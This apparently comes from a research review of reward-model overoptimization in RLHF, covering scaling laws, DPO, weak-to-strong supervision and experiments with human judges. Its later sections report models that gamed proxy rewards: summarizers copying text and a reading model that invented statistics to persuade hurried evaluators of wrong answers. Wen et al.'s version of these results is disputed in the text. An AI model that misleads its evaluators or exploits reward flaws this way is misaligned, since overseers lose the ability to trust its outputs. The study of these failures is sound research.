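Gao and colleagues found that adding a penalty on KL divergence did not change the gold score at a given divergence from the starting model. The penalty made training settle closer to that model, much as stopping early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

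Too strong a constraint can also make results worse. Raychev and colleagues tried five strengths of regularization, and the weakest produced the best stories by the gold model's ratings. But the recorded divergence at that run's best point was only about 0.9 nats, so the comparison is weak evidence about the long runs in which a developer would most want protection.

Developers can also collect new labels on the optimized model's outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score is βd log k higher than with a single round. By this estimate, going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, while going from three to four adds 0.29βd.

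Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the scores of models restarted from the original chatbot stayed above zero even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained under every variant. The shrinking gains fit the logarithm, but the best variant doesn't test the formula cleanly, because it pooled all the labels so far and restarted the chatbot each round.

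Wolf and colleagues also found that new labels could not reliably fix a model that had already been optimized past its turning point. When each round continued from the previous round's chatbot, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot on comparisons without first building a reward model. It raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, so the chatbot's probabilities serve as an implicit reward. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether training this way avoids overoptimization. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 judged how often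 the models' summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

With all three methods, letting the model move further from its starting point improved performance at first and then reduced it. Under loose constraints, models often did best only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the training data, and got worse from there. The smallest model showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately, while the largest was the most resistant, especially with IPO. A larger model is also a larger implicit reward model here, so this may be the same size effect that Gao and colleagues found for proxies.

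The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The experiment therefore supports a rise and then a fall in win rate more firmly than it supports either formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that a finite set of comparisons leaves much of the model's behavior undetermined. Suppose there are three possible answers and two contradictory labels, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. DPO's loss is at its minimum if the model gives each of the first two answers half the time, but also if it always gives the third, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved a substantial share of probability to sequences absent from the data.

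### Two reward models from the same pool of human labels

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic devised a check that needs neither a gold model nor new ratings. They split their crowd workers' comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a chatbot against the first model and scored its answers with both. The two scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's score was higher. Larger reward models were more robust, across sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

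*Dataset Featurization* (2025) repeats the check with best-of-n. On Anthropic's public dataset, the two reward models diverged only slightly, and only for large n. On SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes, they began to diverge at about n = 4. So the point at which a proxy becomes unreliable can differ greatly between datasets.

The split reveals quirks that a reward model picked up from its own half of the data. It can't reveal errors present in both halves, because those raise both scores. Bai and colleagues therefore say the check is not conclusive.

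One of their examples shows how hard it can be to tell the two gaps apart. Anthropic researchers wrote two answers to a question about voting. The better one admitted not knowing the answer, while the worse one claimed to have searched online and gave wrong figures for the Electoral College. The reward models scored the worse one much higher. The researchers suggest that human-written text was too unlike the training data, which would make the error a model gap. If hurried crowd workers would have chosen the same answer, at least part of the error is a label gap.

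### How much optimization a set of labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. A developer has M comparisons and may move the chatbot K nats from a starting model that was chosen without information about the rewards. The average gain in gold reward is then at most

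σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The two terms come from separate arguments. Moving a distribution by K nats can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K), however good the labels are. The labels set the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a typical prompt, and the comparisons carry no information about other responses. Even perfect use of the labels can therefore at most identify the best of those 2pM responses, and the expected maximum of 2pM normal draws grows only as √(log(2pM)).

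For example, if σ = 1 and p = 1%, the limit on the gain with 100,000 comparisons rises until 7.6 nats, where it reaches 3.9. With a million comparisons, it rises until 9.9 nats, where it reaches 4.4. Ten times as many labels therefore extend the rise by only 2.3 nats.

Aouad and colleagues also analyze a dataset that compares every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses. For large budgets, they prove that its gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. The result holds with noisy labels, although more comparisons may be needed before the pattern appears. They advise letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimization.

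The theorem supports the first half of that advice better than the second. Past the recommended budget, the upper limit stops rising, but the proof doesn't show that quality falls. In the construction that nearly reaches this limit, the proxy equals the expected gold reward given the labels, so optimizing it harder can't lower the expected gold reward. The danger of a decline comes from trained reward models, which have errors of their own.

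To test the rule on trained models, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and arranged them in pairs, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any n.

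For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The √log M form also fitted well for the larger proxies and for an idealized version of KL-penalized reinforcement learning, which weights each response by the exponential of its proxy reward. It still explained about 95% or more of the variation when random noise had changed a third of the labels. The fit does not depend on exactly normal rewards, since the gold scores were skewed for the four prompts examined.

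The evidence is much weaker on whether the peak grows with √log M or with log M. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and tests found no significant difference between the two. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better, at 95.4% against 95.1% for √log M. The tests also found no significant difference for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy in the noisy version of the idealized reinforcement-learning experiment, but they favored √log M for both larger proxies with noiseless labels.

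This ambiguity is unsurprising, because √log M is almost a straight-line function of log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The difference would matter for a much larger dataset. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 300 million would add 85% of the gain seen across the whole experiment under the √log M rule and 111% under the log M rule.

The fits concern the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so the advice on budgets rests mostly on the theorem. Each increase in M added new prompts while keeping 300 comparisons per prompt, so a developer who collected more labels on the same prompts might see a different curve. Aouad and colleagues leave to future work tests with human preferences and with actual training of the chatbot.

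### Curves that never turn, and curves that turn twice

Like normal noise, a constant error produces no turning point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. The model still ranks the answers correctly, so stronger selection does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways quality can change in best-of-n as n increases: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

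Contrary to what they state, the curve can change direction more than once for a bounded measure of quality. Suppose a model's outputs, ordered from lowest to highest reward, are 50% bad, then 49% good, then 0.99% bad, and finally 0.01% good. The chance that the highest-reward draft is good rises to 93% with 6 drafts, falls to about 5% with 450, and exceeds 99% with 50,000.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a version that covers such cases. The best-of-n curve can't change direction more often than a plot of average quality against rank, with all outputs ranked by reward. The top of the ranking matters most, since with 64 drafts the winner comes from about the top 1% of outputs half the time.

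Gui and colleagues then looked for declines on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, science questions and programming. They used a public collection with 32 answers per prompt from four language models and 65 combinations of task and reward model. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a second test, four reward models each ranked 256 answers per mathematics problem. The only clear decline occurred when one reward model received the answers without the question. Its accuracy peaked with 4 answers to choose from and was 6 percentage points lower with 256.

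Correctness is a stricter standard than a gold model's score, because it also exposes mistakes that a reward model inherited from its labels. It is therefore encouraging that declines were rare, but the optimization pressure was mild. Choosing among 32 drafts amounts to 2.5 nats and choosing among 256 to 4.5, compared with 10 in the longest run by Gao and colleagues. A flaw confined to the top one in 10,000 outputs would hardly affect the results until the number of drafts reached the thousands.

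### When the gold model is not the last word

The experiments on proxy size, data and retraining measure only the model gap, because the gold model also supplies the labels. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, since real labelers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

One sample from the experiment shows how far a gold score can be from good judgment. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 drafts, best-of-n selected "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. With 30,000 drafts, it selected an answer about a pothole, which got 0.55. The gold score rose, though most people would say a wrong answer had replaced the right one.

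The creative-writing study has a similar weakness. Raychev and colleagues trained their gold model on Reddit votes, and it agreed with 79% of held-out votes on human-written stories. In one of the more successful runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. A judge who compares two stories at a time cannot penalize this repetition, though a reader of several would notice it. The gold model generally favored writers trained by judges that answered immediately. A different, larger model preferred those writers' stories in only 52.5% of 80 pairs, too close to half to confirm the advantage.

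In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) came closer to simulating a label gap. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini checking each response against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, both this cheap judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded answers to a separate set of questions with physician-written criteria. Training used the cheap judge's grades directly, without a learned reward model, so R equaled Q by construction.

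The stronger judge's score rose to 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. The decline was steeper on science questions, at about 22 points from the peak. Removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step reduced that decline to between 16 and 18 points.

A constant difference in strictness between the judges could not produce these opposite trends. A turning point therefore appeared without any error in predicting the cheap labels, although the change from training to test questions may have contributed. Both judges applied the same criteria, so the experiment could not detect anything those criteria left out. The stronger judge is also a model, and its mistakes may have changed as the answers did.

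## Weak-to-strong experiments: when a capable learner copies its supervisor's mistakes

In a weak-to-strong experiment, a small model labels a set of questions, a larger model trains on those labels, and researchers score both models against the correct answers. The small model's labels stand in for cheap human labels, and the correct answers for considered judgment. Because the tasks have known answers, researchers don't have to rely on a judge that may be wrong.

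Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. They first trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels alone. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers and used its score as the ceiling, the best result they could expect from the student.

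Performance gap recovered is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

Performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered 15 of 30 points, or half the gap.

A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have no model gap, but it would inherit the whole label gap and recover nothing. To get from 60% to 75%, it has to disagree with its supervisor on at least 15 questions in every 100. The student can improve on the labels only by failing to match some of them, whereas in the simulations with gold reward models any such failure was a defect.

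### Results by task

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or ethics | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovers more |
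| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student are close in size | Recovers less |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

The poor result on the preference task matters most for RLHF because reward models are trained to do this task. But the answers counted as correct were human comparisons collected to train ChatGPT's reward models, so the 10% measures progress from a small model's labels towards human labels, which may differ from considered judgment.

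Burns and colleagues also trained the student to match a mixture of the weak label and its own current answer, with up to 75% of the weight on its own answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI says GPT-4 trained this way under a GPT-2-level supervisor performs somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The method also used an assumption about how many answers should be "yes", which makes it impractical for tasks with many possible answers.

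No method worked in all three settings. Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the one that supervised it, improved results in chess but not on the preference task. There, first training the student on the text of the chatbot answers, without any preferences, raised the share of the gap recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points.

### Accuracy that peaks during training

On the preference task, students much larger than their supervisors improved at first and then got worse, while their fit to the weak labels kept improving. The decline began well before they had gone through the training data once, so they were learning the pattern of their supervisors' mistakes rather than memorizing individual examples.

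An experimenter who has the correct answers can stop training when the student's accuracy peaks. On the language tasks, this recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. A developer with only weak labels could stop when the student agrees best with held-out weak labels, but this gained only about 5 of the 15 points. On the preference task, stopping at the true peak gained about 5 points. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the highest point on a noisy curve is partly due to luck.

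The rise and fall resembles the curves that Gao and colleagues found, but their optimization changed the chatbot's outputs. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the questions and weak labels stay fixed, and training changes only how closely the student fits those labels. The label gap therefore can't widen. A supervisor that was right about 60% of the questions at the start is still right about 60% at the end, but the number of its mistakes that the student shares changes.

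RLHF fits a reward model to labels and then optimizes against that model. Burns and colleagues studied only the fitting, so they left open whether the reward model would hold up under optimization. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee that it would, as Gans's example showed.

### Errors that are easy to copy

A supervisor's accuracy was a poor predictor of its student's performance. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same number of mistakes in different places. When they flipped labels at random, students often kept improving throughout training, because random errors largely average out, unlike errors that follow a pattern. When they flipped the labels of the longest questions, students learned the mistakes much faster.

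Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. This encouraging result may depend on a small language model's mistakes being hard to predict. Burns and colleagues tested the case where they are very easy to predict by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, so that the student could copy it directly. The average gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from around 80% to about 5% with the mixed target.

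### Inherited and filtered errors

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) work out the theory for students that learn by linear regression and related methods. Their basic point is that a student inherits those of its supervisor's errors that it can represent and filters out the rest.

Suppose a student learns to predict a supervisor's house price estimates from floor area alone. If the supervisor overprices large houses, the student will too, because that error varies with floor area. If the supervisor overprices houses with blue doors and underprices the others, the student will learn almost none of this error, as long as door color is unrelated to size and the errors cancel out overall.

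With unlimited data, the student's average squared error is the sum of two parts. One is the error it would make even with perfect labels, for instance because floor area doesn't fully determine price. The other is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent. Li and Cai give an example with two cases, and the supervisor's average squared error is 5 in each.

| | Mostly filtered | Mostly inherited |
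|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' error | 5 | 5 |
| Part the student can represent | 1 | 4 |
| Student's error with perfect labels | 2 | 2 |
| Student's error with weak labels | 3 | 6 |

The student is better than its supervisors in the first case and worse in the second, though the supervisors are equally accurate in both. A more flexible student would add less error of its own but could copy more from its supervisors. A student that could represent everything would reproduce its supervisors' predictions, so its error would be exactly 5 in both cases. But the larger students in Burns and colleagues' experiments copied fewer mistakes, so what a real model learns in a short training run must depend on more than what it could represent.

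We can't tell from unlabeled data whether a student that departs from its supervisor has lost useful information or corrected a mistake. Suppose the supervisor adds a premium for gardens when predicting house prices, and the student drops it because it sees only floor area. We can see that the premium is gone by comparing their predictions, but we need real sale prices to find out whether gardens make houses more expensive.

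Li and Cai construct two sets of correct answers that are both consistent with the same supervisors, students and unlabeled data. Under the first set, a student trained on the first supervisor's labels does worse than that supervisor, with a squared error of 4.25 compared with 3.25. Under the second, the same student does better, with 8.25 compared with 11.25. Any rule that predicts without correct labels whether the student will do better than its supervisor must therefore be wrong at least half the time under one of the two sets.

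The number of correct labels needed to choose between supervisors depends on the number of supervisors, not on the size of the student. With five supervisors, at most four quantities are unknown, and with n correct labels, the expected loss from weighting the supervisors badly shrinks in proportion to 4/n. Randomly chosen labels may still miss rare cases entirely.

These results assume squared error and a student whose predictions depend linearly on its training labels, so they don't cover ordinary training of a large language model. All of Li and Cai's experiments are synthetic. In one simulated set of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions, but 0.34 when they were more structured.

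### When more training or more labels do harm

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows how a student can learn something its supervisor could not, and then lose it. In the paper's artificial task, 40% of inputs contained only easy clues to the right answer, 30% only hard clues and 30% both, all mixed with noise. The supervisor could use only the easy clues, so it could answer 70% of inputs correctly and had to guess on the rest. Guessing would be right half the time, which made its best expected accuracy 85%. It reached 85.1%.

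Its labels were nearly always right on inputs with both kinds of clue. From those inputs, a more flexible student could learn what the hard clues meant and then use them on inputs where its supervisor had only guessed. Whether it did so depended on the number of labels and the length of training:

- With 75 labels, the student memorized its training data and did about as well as its supervisor on new inputs.
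- With 2,000, it also fitted all the labels, wrong ones included, but ended up more accurate than its supervisor.
- With 20,000, it soon got nearly all new inputs right while matching only about 85% of its training labels. With further training, it matched more of the labels and its accuracy on new inputs fell.

In the last case, a developer who watched only the fit to the labels would have seen steady progress and no reason to stop. Oh and colleagues suggest that the correct labels have little further effect on training once the student has fitted them, so the wrong labels start to dominate. They prove that the student succeeds early on, but observed the later decline only in experiments.

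Another experiment used a modified set of handwritten digits. With 500 weak labels, the student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its supervisor. It was 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 labels, but only 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The direction fits the theory, but the evidence is weak because each figure is an average of five runs, and the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4 points across runs.

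Limiting the number of weak labels can also keep a student from absorbing all of its supervisor's mistakes, even without early stopping. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study a student that has the same capacity and learning rule as its supervisor and always trains until it fits its labels exactly. Both are linear models. If each has 1,000 coefficients, a student given 1,000 or more weak labels can work out all of the supervisor's coefficients and becomes an exact copy. With fewer labels, it recovers only part of them, mostly in the directions in which the inputs vary most. If the real signal is concentrated in those directions and the supervisor's errors are not, the student outperforms its supervisor.

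A learner trained on too few labels loses too much of the signal, but it starts to reproduce the supervisor's errors if there are too many. The useful range of label counts depends on how unevenly the inputs vary, and there is no gain if they vary equally in every direction. A more accurate supervisor can raise the minimum number of labels, because the learner has less error to remove and so less benefit to offset the lost signal. For one moderately uneven spread of inputs, the paper's formula implies that halving an already small noise variance in the supervisor's own training data quadruples the minimum.

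Zeinalpour and Najafi report that Busbridge and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models in 2025. Past some point, more labels from the weaker model reduced the student's advantage towards zero, even when the student was much larger. But in a second model with a wider student, more labels could help as long as the student's limited width was what kept it from copying the weaker model's errors.

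More data helped in Gao and colleagues' simulations, where the labels were correct by definition. But when a weak supervisor's labels contain systematic mistakes, a student trained on more of them can also learn to copy those mistakes more exactly.

### Learning which weak labels to trust

Another approach is to discard weak labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to use a weak model's internal activations as it finished answering to predict whether its answer was correct. They trained it on one multiple-choice benchmark with known answers and applied it to five others. Students then trained only on the answers with the highest predicted reliability. About 98% of the answers kept were correct, though the weak model averaged 52.6% on the test questions.

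The table gives average test accuracy for four students. The OLMo2 students' supervisor scored 43.1%, and the Qwen3 students' supervisor scored 52.6%.

| Student | No extra training | Random weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
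| Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

For five of eight students, training on trusted labels was statistically indistinguishable from training on correct labels; it was better for one and worse for two. In competition mathematics, trusted labels from a supervisor that solved only 4.3% of the test problems raised an 8-billion-parameter student's score from 18.9% to 26.6%, compared with 27.4% for correct labels. Random weak labels raised it to 26.0%, so most of the gain did not come from filtering the labels.

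These results also show that a high figure for performance gap recovered may be a poor guide to how useful the weak labels were. By that measure, random weak labels recovered 83% of the gap for OLMo2-13B, but the student would have scored 81% with no extra training because it was already far better than its supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure recovery from the student's performance before this training, which gives 12% for random labels and 96% for trusted labels.

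Filtering labels by the supervisor's own confidence is simpler and also works in some settings. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that it did nearly as well as their network for several Qwen3 students if the supervisor was first given five worked examples. Burns and colleagues had less success, finding that it helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%.

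The trust network needs correct labels from a related task, and it became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also uses the supervisor's internal activations. This has no direct equivalent for human raters, so a developer would have to judge the raters' reliability from other evidence, such as their answers to similar questions with known solutions.

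### From model supervisors to human ones

The weak labels in these experiments came from models or from rules the researchers chose. Burns and colleagues suggest testing whether the results hold when people supervise, for example by having third-graders label data for the strongest models. They give two reasons why human labels might be harder to improve on.

The first is that language models learn from human writing, so they may find human mistakes much easier to predict than a small model's mistakes. If so, the experiment in which students could read their supervisor's answer may be the closer comparison, and students there recovered almost nothing. Regular mistakes would be easier for a student to copy than accidental slips, and the hurried readers in the headline studies made a regular mistake, since they tended to believe false items.

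The second reason is that the large models had probably been trained on similar questions, with good human answers, before the experiment. The weak labels may only have brought out knowledge the models already had. A test with images suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two students built on newer image models that had been trained without labels. The students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, closing 58% and 42% of the gap respectively.

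A direct test of the first concern would train two copies of the same model, one on hurried human labels and the other on equally accurate labels from a weak model. If the copy trained on human labels recovered much less of the performance gap, then experiments with model supervisors have made cheap labels look safer than they are.

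## Experiments with human judges: does training on quick approval mislead the people who give it?

When training makes a model's outputs worse, quick human ratings can reveal the decline if the model gap caused it, but may miss it if the label gap did. Two early OpenAI summarization experiments produced an example of each.

### Summarizers that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Paid labelers read four summaries of the same text and picked the best. The largest runs used 60,000 of these choices, collected throughout training so that the reward model would stay accurate as the summarizer changed.

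The labelers preferred the model's summary to a human-written one for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy, reproducing whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Simply taking the first three sentences of the text beat the trained model in 55% of comparisons on Reddit and 60% on news.

Copying has a real advantage in accuracy, because a sentence taken from an article is usually still true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves and found that 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries made only claims that the source supported. For a model trained only on human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. The labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying, so they had good reason to prefer the copying model to the other model.

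The labelers had less reason to prefer the model's summaries to those of human writers. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labelers worked faster by mainly looking for copying, since it is quicker to see that a summary copies the text than to check whether a paraphrase is accurate. Agreement rates also suggest that labelers and researchers were judging different things. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a labeler agreed only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Because the same pool of labelers supplied the training data and graded the finished model, the grades could not reveal the shortcut.

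A later check suggests that the labelers were partly right. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that their own, better-trained labelers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. They examined 143 of these comparisons, 20 of which showed a strong preference. Of the human summaries in those 20, 13 left out a key point and 10 added information that wasn't in the article. Poor human summaries may therefore explain part of the apparent label gap on news. On Reddit posts, however, the new labelers rated simple copying poorly, while the 2019 labelers had preferred the first three sentences to the human summary 97% of the time.

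### A decline that labelers could see

To get more careful labels, Stiennon and colleagues gave labelers practice comparisons with explanations, answered their questions in a shared chat room and fired the lowest performers. Labelers also had to write down what they understood from each summary before reading the post. On pairs of summaries from a model not trained with RLHF, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so a labeler predicted a researcher's verdict about as well as another researcher did. Collecting the roughly 65,000 comparisons was expensive and took thousands of hours.

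The researchers then trained several summarizers against an earlier version of the reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare the results with human summaries. As the models moved further from their starting point, labelers liked the summaries more at first and then less. Eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices. Summaries from a model that had moved 250 nats were long and full of oddities, though still gave the rough gist of the post. The finished models had moved only 14 and 18 nats.

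*AlpacaFarm* (2023) also found that people preferred a model's outputs more often as it was optimized further, and then less often. It attributes part of the decline to inconsistent annotators, whose labels produce a worse reward model. A single annotator agreed with the majority of three others only 66% of the time.

These turning points come from the model gap, even though the experiments used human ratings instead of a gold model. The labelers could see that the outputs had become worse while the reward model scored them higher. A drop in human ratings is therefore evidence that the raters were not completely fooled.

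Stiennon and colleagues also measured agreement at two levels of optimization. Judges compared pairs of summaries from the same 6.7-billion-parameter model, either before or after RLHF.

| Who had to agree | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| A labeler and the reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| A labeler and ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a human summary | 56.9% | 49.9% |

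The fall among labelers could be due to chance, since the second figure has a standard error of 5.9 points. It could also reflect restriction of range, since summaries from an optimized model probably differ less in quality. Even the researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, which came from a single RLHF model. When labelers compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, they agreed with researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other.

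On this task, moderate optimization produced no measurable gap between the judgments of trained labelers and those of researchers. But anyone can check a short summary against a Reddit post in a minute or two, and the researchers may also have had blind spots.

### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses two tasks that are much harder to check in the time allowed but have known correct answers. For each output, the researchers therefore had a training reward (R), a hurried person's verdict (Q) and the truth (C).

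The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators could see the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right, and reading all of it at a typical 240 words a minute would take about fifteen minutes. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

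The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. The model wrote a Python program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write their own test cases and run the program on them. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

The evaluators were more skilled than typical crowd workers. Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 computer science and engineering students with Python experience for the programming task. They paid evaluators more for correct verdicts. For each task, the evaluators judged the model's answers to 250 questions, both before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced an answer. Nobody saw the same question twice.

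The training used three rewards. Two were reward models for the reading task, one trained on earlier human verdicts on the same kind of argument and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This rule imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

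| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier verdicts | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. In the first case, people were wrong more than half the time.

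The last column gives the false positive rate, which rose by about 24 points on the reading task and 18 on programming. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise must come from wrong answers becoming more convincing rather than from a change in which questions the model missed.

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors when judging the model's output after RLHF, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. They didn't put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes for both versions on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540).

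Evaluators' comments suggest how RLHF changed the reading model's arguments. The model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the original model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. After RLHF, these arguments were coherent. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

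Wrong programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators found them hard to follow and relied on their own tests instead. The programs often passed all of these tests, whereas wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first one.

A further experiment used correctness itself as the reward. Correctness improved, and the model misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, had made the errors harder to spot.

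### A reward model that never saw the story

Later researchers often cited these results as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on the work but found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026).

In the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story. The model in training usually lacked the information to answer too, because the code cut each story down to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, each trained model settled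 on one letter, A or B, and chose it about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

A model in this position can earn more reward by arguing better but not by being right more often, so the setup favored the behavior that Wen and colleagues reported.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward and several corrections. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, gave the story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

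They also took the full story away again while keeping the new model and the reasoning step. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so access to the story clearly mattered a lot. But accuracy didn't fall during training, whereas it had fallen in their rerun of the original. Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, entirely to the missing information. But in this test the fall disappeared even though the information was still missing, so switching models or adding the reasoning step must have played some part. Flat accuracy also doesn't rule out Wen and colleagues' original claim that the model was becoming more persuasive.

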